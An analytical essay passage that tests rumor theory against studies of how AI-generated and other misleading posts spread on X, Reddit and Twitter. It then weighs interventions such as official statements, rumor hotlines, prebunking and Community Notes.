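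Even if the theory predicted campaigns' subjects well, it would not predict much about how far their posts spread. Overload, Doppelgänger and Storm-1516 all attacked Ukraine and the governments that support it, and all exploited hostility to the same leaders. EEAS found that only Storm-1516 attracted genuine engagement and entered public debate, with posts that received between 5,000 and 4 million views. It was also the only one of the three that paid influencers with their own audiences.

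## Do diffusion studies fit the theory?

Records of campaigns show what operators posted, but rumor theory is mostly about what ordinary people pass on. Diffusion studies measure this by following large numbers of posts and counting the reposts, replies and likes each attracts. Researchers have used Community Notes, the correction system on X, to compare a huge number of misleading posts, including thousands made with AI. None of them set out to test the rumor law on AI content, but it would have predicted some of their results and not others.

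### What AI posts are about

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 91,452 misleading posts that received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to classify, from each note, whether the post contained AI-generated content, which flagged 4,577 posts, about 5 percent. They then used a model to label the topic and tone of 1,500 of the flagged posts and 1,500 others.

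| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| About health | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| Positive tone | 24% | 16% |
| Negative tone | 43% | 51% |

For every other topic, including politics, the two groups differed by no more than two percentage points. If these shares apply to the whole collection, AI accounts for about 9 percent of the misleading posts about entertainment but only about 1 percent of those about health.

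The rumor law has no term for how someone made a post, so it would predict the same mix of topics in both groups. It would also predict more rumor about health than about celebrities, since health matters more to most people. The excess of entertainment fits the idea that cheaper tools make minor subjects worth faking, but it may also reflect what image generators are good for. A false claim about a vaccine study is usually a sentence that a picture adds little to, whereas a joke about a pop star or the Pope may depend entirely on the picture.

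The difference in tone is a smaller problem for the theory. Knapp's wartime rumors were overwhelmingly hostile or fearful. AI posts were more cheerful than other misleading posts, but negative AI posts still outnumbered positive ones by almost two to one.

### How far AI posts travel

After adjusting for the type of media, the month, and the account's followers, age and verification, AI posts drew on average about 11 percent more reposts, 34 percent more likes and 10 percent more views than other misleading posts. The gap remained in the 3,000 labeled posts when Drolsbach and Pröllochs also adjusted for topic and tone, so the extra entertainment in AI posts does not explain all of it.

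The paper is inconsistent about the size of the accounts that posted AI content. According to the abstract, they were smaller than the others, but the main text lists an average of 950,660 followers for them and 585,671 for the others. A table in the supplement reverses the two numbers. The table must be right, because 95 percent of the posts were not AI-generated, so the average for those posts has to be close to the overall average of 932,393. AI posts did come from smaller accounts, and they spread further despite that.

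If AI posts get 10 percent more views, 11 percent more reposts and 34 percent more likes, then a person who sees one is about as likely to repost it as any other misleading post, but roughly 22 percent more likely to like it (1.34 divided by 1.10). In the raw averages, which don't adjust for media type or account size, AI posts get about 11 percent more reposts per view. The evidence that people enjoy AI content is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are keener to pass it on, which is fairly weak.

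Drolsbach and Pröllochs also had the model rate how believable each post was, and concluded that AI posts were slightly less believable. The ratings barely support this. The model rated 45 percent of AI posts highly believable, compared with 42 percent of the others, but it also rated a slightly larger share of AI posts hardly believable. Scoring low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2 gives an average of 1.13 for AI posts and 1.12 for the others. The model rated 10 percent of AI posts and 11 percent of the others highly harmful. These ratings are a model's predictions of how people would react, so they are poor evidence about belief or harm.

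### Likes, reposts and replies

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built a larger dataset called CONVEX from 66,135 notes on images and 86,131 notes on videos, each paired with the post it concerned. Unlike Drolsbach and Pröllochs, they included notes that raters never agreed were helpful. They used keywords in the notes and a model that could read both text and pictures to sort the posts into AI-generated media and two older kinds of visual deception, miscaptioned media and edited media.

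A post counted as viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1 percent for its month, with images and videos ranked separately. The *virality share* of a category is its share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. If AI images made up 10 percent of all images in a month and 15 percent of the viral ones, their virality share would be 1.5.

| | Share of images | Virality share, images | Share of videos | Virality share, videos |
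|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

AI-generated media is disproportionately likely to go viral, but miscaptioned media is so common that it still makes up more than half of the viral images and almost three-quarters of the viral videos. The monthly figures are also noisy, because one percent of the images, spread over almost three years, is only about 20 viral images a month. Three of those would be AI-generated if AI-generated images were no more likely than others to go viral.

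The rumor law does not predict this advantage, because a fake's origin affects neither the importance of its subject nor how unsettled the facts are. A defender could argue that a forger can make exactly the picture people are waiting for, as happened with the elderly couple in Paris, while someone who miscaptions old footage is limited to what exists. But then AI posts should provoke at least as much discussion as miscaptioned ones, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that they provoked less.

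They measured this with an engagement index. For each post they took the number of reposts, replies and likes, converted each to a logarithm so that a few enormous posts would not dominate, and calculated how many standard deviations it lay above or below that month's average. They then combined the three results:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Likes count double so that passive approval weighs as much as the two active responses combined. Three invented posts show how the index works.

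| Invented post | z(reposts) | z(replies) | z(likes) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular in every way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Much liked, otherwise ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Much argued over, few extra likes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Miscaptioned media consistently had a higher median index than AI-generated media, for both images and videos. The index measures the balance between responses, not their number, so a post that is popular in every way scores 0. This finding therefore agrees with Drolsbach and Pröllochs, who found that AI posts got more engagement of every kind, especially likes.

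The theory would have predicted the high index of miscaptioned media. A real video with a false place or date usually concerns a real event, such as a riot or a missile strike, and people who want to know what happened will ask about it, argue over it and pass it on. Shibutani's account of rumor essentially describes this conversation. But replies are an imperfect measure of this conversation, since some probably come from users pointing out where the footage was really filmed.

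### Is a like a rumor?

Rumors spread when people pass them on, so a repost counts as spreading a rumor and a like does not. In Allport and Postman's experiments, a rumor moved only by one person telling another. In the CONVEX study, *viral* mostly means *much liked*, because likes are far more common than reposts. The AI posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied averaged about nine likes per repost, and the other posts averaged about seven.

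The distinction is less clear on a platform that chooses what people see. Recommendation systems take likes into account, so a like can bring a post to strangers even if the person who clicked didn't mean to spread it. Because nobody has repeated the post, the reasons rumor theorists gave for repetition, such as anxiety, a wish for news or hostility to a group, may not apply. Forecasting how many people will see a fake therefore requires a theory of what people enjoy and what the platform promotes, as well as a theory of rumor.

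Repost counts alone don't show whether a post spread from person to person, because a thousand people can repost one celebrity's post without any of them hearing it from a friend. *Structural virality*, the average distance between any two people in a chain of reposts, distinguishes these cases. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* describes long person-to-person chains as common among rumors. Neither of the two X datasets includes the chains, so they can't show whether AI images spread like rumors or like broadcasts.

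### New tools and new fakes

The monthly volume of AI-generated media in CONVEX grew steadily and often jumped around a major model release. Chrysidis and colleagues point to the wide release of DALL-E 3, GPT-4o image generation and Gemini 3 Pro Image for images, and of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 for videos. The volume of edited media stayed roughly level.

Rumor theory gives no reason to expect such jumps, since a new video generator doesn't make a war or an election any more important or unclear. The jumps fit the rival rule that fakes increase after a new tool comes out, whatever the news. They also fit the view that demand for false content is always high and production costs limit supply, although Simon and Altay argue that supply is already more than enough.

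The evidence for the link is a chart with release dates marked on it, and the researchers did not test the link statistically. Companies release tools so often that a surge could easily follow a release by coincidence. If a notable tool came out every two months, a surge at a random time would have a 50% chance of falling in the month after a release. Volume is also measured by Community Notes, which depend on how suspicious users are as well as on how many fakes circulate. Publicity about Sora 2 may have led people to look harder at videos they would previously have accepted.

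A better test would compare notes about AI media in the four weeks before and after each release with notes about miscaptioned media in the same weeks. Miscaptioning requires no new tool, so an event that raised demand for dramatic pictures should increase both kinds of notes, while a new tool should increase only the AI notes. Researchers could also check the topics. A new tool should increase AI fakes on every subject at once, but a rumor-driven surge should be concentrated on whatever was important and unsettled that month.

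### False news before AI

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 *cascades*, or unbroken chains of retweets from one original tweet, on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organizations had judged the claims true, false or mixed. Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread true and false claims equally, so the difference came from people.

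Their explanation was novelty. They compared rumor tweets with the tweets that users had seen in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumor. The false rumors were less similar to what people had been reading than the true ones were, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Allport and Postman's formula doesn't include novelty, but Starbird's list of ten factors does. Novelty may be partly a sign of ambiguity, since nobody has had time to check a claim that has just appeared. But it differs from ambiguity, because an old question can remain unsettled and a new claim can be obviously true or false.

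The theory's claim about importance fits these data better. False political news reached more people and spread more deeply than any other kind of false news, and political rumors increased around the 2012 and 2016 US elections. But urban legends, which few people need for making decisions, were also among the fastest and most viral categories.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later reanalyzed a large collection of Twitter cascades, comparing true and false stories only when they had reached the same number of people. According to Stanford News (2021), the shapes of these cascades were indistinguishable. False news had seemed to spread more deeply and broadly because its cascades were bigger, and bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader. Falsehoods were still more infectious, meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on than a true story.

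Small differences in infectiousness can produce large differences in reach. If each person who shares a claim prompts, on average, 0.5 others to share it, the chain has an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 people. Raising the average by 70 percent, to 0.85, raises the expected total to 1 / (1 − 0.85), or nearly 7. This helps the rumor law, which predicts how much rumor there is but not the shape of its spread. A theory that predicted only how willing people are to repeat a claim could still predict which claims spread very widely.

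### Images on Reddit

The same lesson about size applies to *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a study of AI images on Reddit. It covers 5,660 posts from five communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics. One program classified each post as misinformation or not, and another classified its image as AI-generated or not. The researchers then grouped posts that shared the same image into 1,804 cascades.

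| Misinformation? | AI image? | Average score | Average comments | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6,321 | 423 | 2.3 |
| No | Yes | 1,809 | 204 | 5.1 |
| Yes | No | 35,567 | 2,433 | 2.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 22,991 | 1,282 | 27.0 |

At first sight, this fits rumor theory. AI images without a false claim drew the least attention, which suggests that people respond to the claim rather than the technology. AI images with a false claim led to by far the largest cascades. Chauhan and colleagues also report that these cascades were exceptionally deep, averaging 26 steps.

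The depth, however, mostly results from the method. Reddit often doesn't record which post a user copied, so the researchers linked each post to the one before it unless there was an explicit record of the source. This turns almost any group of reposts into a single chain. In all four rows, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, so depth adds no information about how the images spread.

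The labels are also doubtful. The average post was about three and a half years old and the paper is from 2025, so many of the posts predate 2022, when Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made AI images common. The AI-image detector may have flagged many ordinary edited or low-quality pictures as AI-generated, and the largest cascades may come from old, much-recycled propaganda images that it misclassified. The program that labeled misinformation agreed with human judgment in about 80 percent of a small check.

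### Claims that are partly true

None of the studies of AI content measured ambiguity, but some earlier studies came closer. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, followed 123 stories through about 1.9 million tweets and counted how often each one came back after its first burst of attention. They took verdicts from two American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, on a five-point scale from false to true, and treated the three middle verdicts as ambiguous.

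The study compared a model in which falser stories return more often with one in which more ambiguous stories do. The ambiguity model was 6.6 times as likely, given the data. A model with both effects fitted best, but the effect of falsehood was unstable, while the effect of ambiguity held in nearly every check. Stories rated "mostly false" returned more often than any others. Still, the best models explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how often stories returned and about 6 percent of the variation in how concentrated in time they were.

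This is some of the best evidence for Allport and Postman's second term, ambiguity, but it measures something different from what they had in mind. A fact-checker's "half true" describes a claim whose parts are well known, some right and some wrong. Ambiguity in the rumor law depends on the audience. A complete lie about the driver in Liverpool could be highly ambiguous for an hour, while a politician's half-true statistic may never be ambiguous to anyone who looks it up. Kauk and colleagues also counted returns rather than total spread, included only stories with at least 3,000 tweets, and removed tweets that contradicted the story or contained words such as "fake news".

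Partly true content can matter more than plain falsehood for reasons other than ambiguity. Jennifer Allen and others, cited by Kauk and colleagues, estimated that accurate but misleading vaccine content on Facebook did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Flagged posts were more persuasive to those who saw them, but far fewer people saw them. A genuine news report about a doctor who died after a vaccination leaves readers to draw the wrong conclusion themselves, and a forecast limited to false content would miss such reports.

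Other results on ambiguity are mixed. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) covers Twitter during Chile's mass protests and the pandemic. False content took about two hours to reach 3,000 users, and true content took about six. Imprecise content fell in between, although the law might have predicted that it would spread fastest. Most of the differences between imprecise content and the other kinds were not statistically significant, and the study reconstructed spread from replies, which made up only a fifth of the interactions.

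Timing gives the theory stronger support. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* compares tweets before and after a rumor's truth became known. Tweets supporting a still-unverified rumor drew by far the most retweets. Retweets of supporting tweets fell dramatically once the rumor was settled, whether it turned out true or false, as the law predicts when ambiguity disappears. But settled rumors are also older, and people lose interest in most subjects within days even if nobody answers the question.

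Unverified rumors also seem to go with more negative emotion, as Rosnow's emphasis on anxiety would suggest. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media*, used a language model to score tweets from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). In their largest dataset, which includes the Sydney siege, tweets that started unverified rumors averaged −0.39, compared with −0.21 for true rumors and −0.11 for false ones. These gaps are small on a seven-point scale, and in the smallest dataset the comments on unverified rumors were no more negative than those on other rumors.

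### When a correction divides the audience

In *Rumors in Retweet* (2022), DeVerna and colleagues found that parts of an audience can respond to the same correction in opposite ways. They studied two rumors about the Boston Marathon bombing (that a Saudi student questioned by the FBI was responsible, and that the government had staged the attack) and several about the death of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in jail in 2019. They estimated each user's politics from the politicians and media figures that user followed.

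Before officials corrected the Boston rumors, conservatives spread them about twice as often as liberals. Afterward the ratio rose to nearly ten to one, because liberals shared them less and conservatives shared them more. The Epstein rumors followed almost the same pattern. Each side had a version of the Epstein story that blamed its opponents, and conservatives shared the one about the Clintons 18.6 times as often as liberals shared the one about the Trumps.

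An official answer should reduce ambiguity and therefore rumor, as it apparently did among liberals. If conservatives trusted the authorities less, the law can explain why their rumors persisted. Explaining an increase requires another factor, such as the suspicion of a cover-up that followed the police description in Liverpool. The subject of the rumor probably matters too. A story that blamed a Saudi student fit the views of people who already thought the Obama administration was soft on terrorism, so group hostility may predict who keeps sharing a rumor better than any property of the evidence does.

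The increase may also be smaller than it looks, because DeVerna and colleagues reported rumor tweets as a share of each group's tweets about the bombing. If conservatives' tweets about the bombing fell by 80 percent after the suspects' names came out, and their tweets about the Saudi student fell by 50 percent, the share would rise two and a half times even though the number of rumor tweets halved. The correction would still have failed, but less severely, with committed believers continuing to tweet about the rumor after everyone else had stopped.

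### Headlines in 27 countries

An experiment can test whether people believe AI-written falsehoods, as distinct from whether they spread them, more directly than counts of reposts can. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, each with a picture. Four were real and four were fake, and GPT-4o had produced two of each. Participants weren't told beforehand which were which.

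| Items | How real they seemed (1 to 4) | Willingness to share (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.60 | 1.93 |
| Fake | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| AI-generated | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| Human-made | 2.34 | 1.84 |

People could tell real news from fake to some extent, though they rated 34 percent of the fake items "mostly" or "completely" real. How well they spotted fakes varied with age, education and scores on a test of reflective thinking. Whether a person or a machine had written the item made little difference, either overall or in any subgroup.

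This fits a theory that explains by the audience's situation and ignores the method of production. But finding no difference between AI and human writing supports any theory that has no term for AI. The comparison between countries is a better test. The war presumably matters more to people in countries that border Russia or Ukraine, so under the law they should be more willing to share news about it. Stefkovics and Gere found nearly identical patterns in border countries and elsewhere. People in border countries rated AI-generated fakes 2.13 for realism, against 2.19 in the other countries.

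Several features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. Distance from the border is a crude measure of importance, since the war raised energy prices and defense budgets across Europe. Willingness to share was low everywhere, leaving little room for differences, and what people say they would share is only loosely related to what they do share. The researchers also did not vary how ambiguous the items were. If ambiguity was low for all of them, the law would predict little rumor in any country, however important the war was there.

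### What the counts leave out

The two large datasets of AI content both come from X, which has its own way of distributing posts. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that verified accounts received more views than others but fewer reposts and likes once they allowed for the number of followers. This suggests that X's promotion of those accounts explains part of what spreads. But *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports fakes on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok as well as X, with many items appearing on more than one platform.

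A post enters the datasets only if somebody noticed it and wrote a note. The average post in Drolsbach and Pröllochs's collection had more than two million views, so their finding that AI posts did somewhat better applies to posts that had already attracted attention. They can't tell whether a new AI fake is more or less likely to attract attention than a new miscaptioned clip, because the fakes that nobody saw are missing from both groups.

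Requiring a helpful note adds a further bias. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI videos waited longer than miscaptioned ones for a first note (11.3 hours against 9.1), but that raters agreed on a note for 36 percent of them, compared with about 30 percent of miscaptioned videos. A dataset of helpful notes will therefore overrepresent AI videos. The higher rate of agreement also suggests that AI videos are easier to settle once someone examines them, which under the law would make them less likely to become lasting rumors.

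Machines assigned most of the labels in these studies. To check their model's labels, Drolsbach and Pröllochs asked three research assistants to review 400 posts. The assistants saw AI content in 75 percent of the posts the model had marked as AI-generated and in 22 percent of those it had not. These rates would imply that about a quarter of all 91,452 posts involved AI, compared with the 5 percent the model marked. The assistants probably saw AI in some posts that had none, since their agreement with each other was only fair, but the true share is uncertain. Chrysidis and colleagues' labels matched human judgment at least 87 percent of the time. They also tested six automated detectors on the images themselves, and the best was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The detectors caught a smaller share of AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023, so studies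 that rely on such tools will probably miss more of the newest fakes.

The most serious gap for rumor theory is that neither study recorded what people could have known when a post appeared. Community Notes correct a post, usually hours later, using information that has come out since. The notes alone therefore don't show whether a fake appeared when no information was available or contradicted a police statement from the day before.

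### A direct test

Researchers could fill that gap with data they mostly already have. Posts are time-stamped, and archives preserve what police forces, election offices and news agencies had published when each post appeared. For each post, raters would record the question it claims to answer, such as who drove the car, and judge whether a reliable answer was available at the time. As in the fair sample of events described earlier, raters should not know the outcome, and search volume could serve as a measure of importance.

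The sample should include randomly chosen posts without notes and cover at least one other platform. Researchers would again have to compare posts of the same age, so that they don't mistake the passage of time for the effect of an official answer.

The main result would be a post's reposts and replies per view, compared between when the question is open and when it is closed. Reporting these separately from likes and views would also help explain why AI posts do better, because each explanation predicts an advantage on a different measure.

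| Why AI posts might do better | Where the advantage should appear |
|---|---|
| They supply evidence that people are waiting for | Reposts and replies per view, mainly while the question is open |
| They are entertaining | Likes per view, whether or not the question is open |
| The platform shows them to more people | Views, with reposts per view unchanged |

The figures from Drolsbach and Pröllochs look most like a mixture of the last two explanations. But their averages combine celebrity jokes with fakes about shootings, so the first explanation could be correct for the shootings alone.

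Such a study could be fairly small if ambiguity has a large effect. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs's data, the standard deviation of repost counts is about 2.2 times the average. With that much variation, researchers would need about 300 posts of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase in reposts from an open question. They would need about 6,500 of each to detect an 11 percent increase, which is the size of the gap between AI posts and the rest.

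## Which interventions does the theory support?

Police forces and election offices have to decide what to say long before anyone runs a test like that, and the rumor law suggests where their effort might help. Officials can do little to change how important a stabbing is to a town, but they can reduce ambiguity by speaking publicly. Later versions of the theory add two more targets, since Rosnow stressed anxiety and Chorus added critical ability to the formula. But several of the best-tested measures mainly change what people believe about a post that is already spreading, and the law has no term for belief.

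### Speaking sooner

The best evidence for filling information gaps is Wack and colleagues' finding that states that allowed early ballot processing attracted fewer misinformation stories in 2020, although close races may explain part of the difference. A law allowing early processing shortens the wait for results in every later election, and nobody has to predict the rumors first. Early processing takes staff time and carries some risk that partial results leak.

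Some information gaps cost little to fill. Several Oregon counties now text or email voters as their ballots move through the mail. Oregon Secretary of State Tobias Read put the cost at "pennies per voter per election" (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*). Tracking tells voters where their own ballots are, which matters to them, but it can't settle stories about other people's ballots, such as suitcases of them arriving at night.

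An official who has no facts to release can still say so. "We have not yet confirmed that the man we arrested was the driver" adds little news, but it signals that nobody is hiding the answer. Shibutani thought visible censorship increased the demand for unofficial news. In Liverpool, some false posts exploited the question that such a statement would have addressed.

Promising another update at a fixed time may help a little more, since people who know when to expect an answer have less reason to settle for a guess in the meantime. Nobody seems to have run a trial of either practice, though one would be easy. Electricity companies, which send thousands of messages during power cuts, could include the time of the next update in a random half of them, then compare how many customers in each group call or post guesses about the cause.

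### Rumor clinics and hotlines

During the Second World War, more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada ran rumor clinics, columns like Knapp's that printed a rumor and explained why it was false. According to Smithsonian magazine, critics complained that the clinics spread hearsay to a larger audience. The government's campaign released large quantities of facts and rarely mentioned the rumors. Allport and Postman found it hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced rumor, but thought they had at least made people "rumor conscious".

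The closest thing to an evaluation is Floyd Allport and Lepkin's 1945 survey, which found that regular readers of a clinic's debunking column believed the rumors somewhat less than other people did, though they may have been more skeptical to begin with. The survey also found that repetition was associated with belief, as critics had feared.

Whether a rumor clinic helps probably depends on how far the rumor has already spread. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who hear a rumor believe it, and a debunking column cuts this to 10. Suppose also that 3 of every 100 readers who first learn of the rumor from the column later remember it as true.

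| Readers who had already heard the rumor | Believers without the column | Believers with the column |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 6.5% |

These inputs are invented, but any similar ones also support debunking rumors that many people have heard and leaving obscure ones alone.

Chicago tried a different method in July 1967, when it opened a rumor control center with ten telephone lines that residents could call to ask whether a story was true. The center had direct lines to the police and the mayor's office. By the end of the decade, about a hundred American cities had such a center. Manuel Salinas, a federal mediator, later recalled that a caller might report that fifty cars were coming down the highway, and staff would check and then confirm or deny it.

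A hotline repeats a rumor only to people who have already heard it, so it avoids the main danger of the clinics. But its callers are people who suspect the story may be false and trust the city enough to ask. Bertram Levine, who wrote a history of the mediation service that helped set up many of the centers, credited them with limiting chaos during disorders. He was sympathetic to the centers, and there seems to be no good comparison of cities with and without one. A simple comparison would make the centers look worse than they were, because cities opened them when they expected trouble.

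### Official accounts

Cynthia Andrews and colleagues (2016) studied what happened on Twitter when official accounts denied two rumors. The University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016) describes the results. One rumor falsely claimed that police were conducting raids in Lakemba during the Sydney siege. Most of the tweets affirming it traced back to five accounts. After the police denied it, tweets about the rumor came at a rate of one a second, and 90 percent of them were retweets of the denial. But nearly all the affirming tweets came in the first hour and 20 minutes, before the police responded, so the rumor may already have been fading.

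The other rumor began on a Saturday in January 2015, when flight-tracking websites seemed to show a hijacking code from a WestJet plane flying from Vancouver to Mexico. The rumor generated more than 27,000 tweets. No communications staff were on duty, but an employee on the social media team noticed it from home about 20 minutes after it appeared. The airline was almost certain the code was an error, but the plane was in its final descent and security rules barred direct contact. WestJet denied the hijacking anyway and confirmed the denial five minutes later. Talk of a hijacking dropped rapidly.

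The two cases are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem. In both, the denial succeeded and turned out to be true. The plane rumor would have ended within the hour whatever the airline said, because the plane was about to land. Neither rumor set political camps against each other, whereas conservatives shared the Boston rumor about a Saudi student at a higher rate after officials corrected it.

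The lesson is easy to apply. WestJet afterward prepared more messages that its staff can post without a manager's approval. Starbird, one of the researchers, argued that whoever runs the account must be able to act at once, because a crisis can change completely in 20 minutes.

### Calm and trusted messengers

If anxiety makes people repeat rumors, as Rosnow thought, officials might reduce rumors by giving people something useful to do, such as a number to call about missing relatives or a way to check that a ballot arrived. Krafft and Spiro (2019), in *Keeping Rumors in Proportion*, cite evidence that easing anxiety about an issue can stop rumors from forming. The experiments by Anthony and by Walker and Beckerle are consistent with this, although the experimenters did not try to calm anyone. Pezzo and Beckstead's results are discouraging, because the anxiety a rumor caused usually had no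 overall effect on whether people passed it on.

Krafft and Spiro also object to suppressing rumors in general. Surveys that collected all circulating rumors found that most were true or had some basis in truth, so an official who stops every rumor also stops useful warnings. Krafft and Spiro suggest keeping belief in proportion to the evidence. If a rumor has about even odds of being true, more sharing is acceptable when 20 percent of people believe it, but less would be better when 80 percent do. Slides from the National Academies similarly recommend the word "rumor" on the grounds that rumors can be informative and that the word preserves trust, presumably because officials who call a claim "misinformation" look foolish if it turns out to be true.

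Choosing the right messenger may matter more than calming people. In the earlier example of a police statement, average rumor fell from 0.72 to 0.41 when half the public trusted the police. If a mayor, an imam or a football club repeated the same facts and convinced 40 percent of everyone else, average rumor would fall to about 0.28. Survey experiments in the United States and Brazil by John Carey and colleagues (2025) support the idea. People became more confident in elections and believed less in fraud after reading assurances from sources who seemed to be speaking against their own side's interest. But officials can't order such people to speak, and someone who vouches for the authorities too often may lose the trust that made them useful.

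### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. Of the interventions, it depends most on forecasting, and it has been tested in more randomized trials than official statements have.

In the largest test on a real platform, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices, and ran them as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers did roughly 5 percent better on a question about a technique than people who had not seen the advertisement. The gain was small, and the test measured whether people could recognize a technique, not whether they shared fewer falsehoods.

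Mitchell Linegar and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write articles warning about specific election rumors, and tested them on more than 4,000 registered American voters. Voters who read a warning believed the rumor less, even a week later. If AI can write warnings as cheaply as forgers can make fakes, election offices could afford one for each county and language. Carey and colleagues found that prebunking with facts about election security increased confidence, and the facts seemed to contribute more to the increase than the warning that false claims were coming.

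Supporters and critics of prebunking both accept that it has limits. In their review of earlier research, Rani and colleagues note that it often generalizes poorly and requires someone to anticipate the manipulation. Nobody could have prebunked the claim about the robbed couple in Paris a week ahead, for example. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* that broad warnings also do little against a specific false claim that suddenly goes viral.

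The value of a specific warning depends on how likely the rumor is to spread, which is what a forecast estimates. Suppose again that 3 of every 100 people who first hear a rumor in a correction come to believe it, and that a warning prevents 15 of every 100 from believing a rumor that does spread. If p is the chance that it spreads, the warning's benefit equals its harm when 0.15 × p = 0.03 × (1 − p), which gives a p of one in six. An office that prebunks everything it can imagine will mostly introduce people to rumors they would never have heard. Familiar rumors, such as claims about late-arriving ballots, easily exceed the one-in-six threshold. For unfamiliar ones, it is safer to explain how ballots are counted without mentioning the rumor, which is close to what the government did in the war.

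But facts alone may not be enough. In a profile by the University of Washington (2026), Starbird says that both "faulty frames" and false evidence mislead people. Someone who already believes that officials steal elections will see a news camera's black case as a ballot box, even after reading a guide to vote counting.

### Community Notes

A Community Note appears on the misleading post itself, so the correction is mostly seen by people who have seen the claim. Notes therefore avoid most of the rumor clinics' problem, but it is difficult to attach them in time.

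In a randomized test X ran during the pilot, users who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misleading post. Chuai and colleagues studied the full rollout, which reached American users in October 2022 and everyone else that December, and found no clear fall in reposts or likes. They concluded that notes probably appeared too late, after a post's fastest growth.

Later work largely reconciles the two results. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, weighted to match its growth until the note appeared.

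| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Reposts fell far more than views did, so each viewer was about 38 percent less likely to repost the post (0.539 / 0.865 = 0.62). That is slightly better than the pilot result. The columns differ because about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the average note appeared. If notes had arrived after a quarter of the reposts, the same effect would have cut the lifetime total by about 35 percent.

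Only 17 percent of the posts in the study displayed a note. If those posts had attracted as many reposts on average as the rest, notes would have reduced reposts of all the posts that someone had tried to correct by only about 2 percent. A study of the whole rollout could easily miss an effect that small.

Studies disagree even about the direct effect of Community Notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) cites one analysis that found a 61 percent fall in the spread of misleading posts and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect. Another study found that users gained followers and engagement after one of their posts received a note. The evidence on belief is more consistent. People shown notes were better at identifying misleading posts and trusted the notes more than bare warning flags, whatever their politics.

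Most proposed notes are never published. Chrysidis and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11.5 percent are. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 9 percent, with an average wait of 26 hours after the post, and 6 percent for Meta's version. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that the median first note took 10.4 hours to write and another 7.2 hours to get a verdict.

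The rating system causes much of this. X shows a note when its score reaches 0.40, and Laprevotte shows that the score is roughly

r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is the average rating after adjusting for how generous and how partisan each rater is. A note with an r of 0.8 needs 9 ratings, but a note with an r of 0.5 needs 36. The rule protects against a few friends pushing a note through. It also holds back many good notes, because about a third of the unpublished notes that passed every other check would have been published if ratings of the same quality had kept coming. Of the older notes in that group, 44 percent got no further ratings after their first day.

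Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 real notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. When both systems published a note, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours. A lower threshold for publication would also make it easier to push bad notes through, and simulations suggest that a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters can already suppress notes they dislike.

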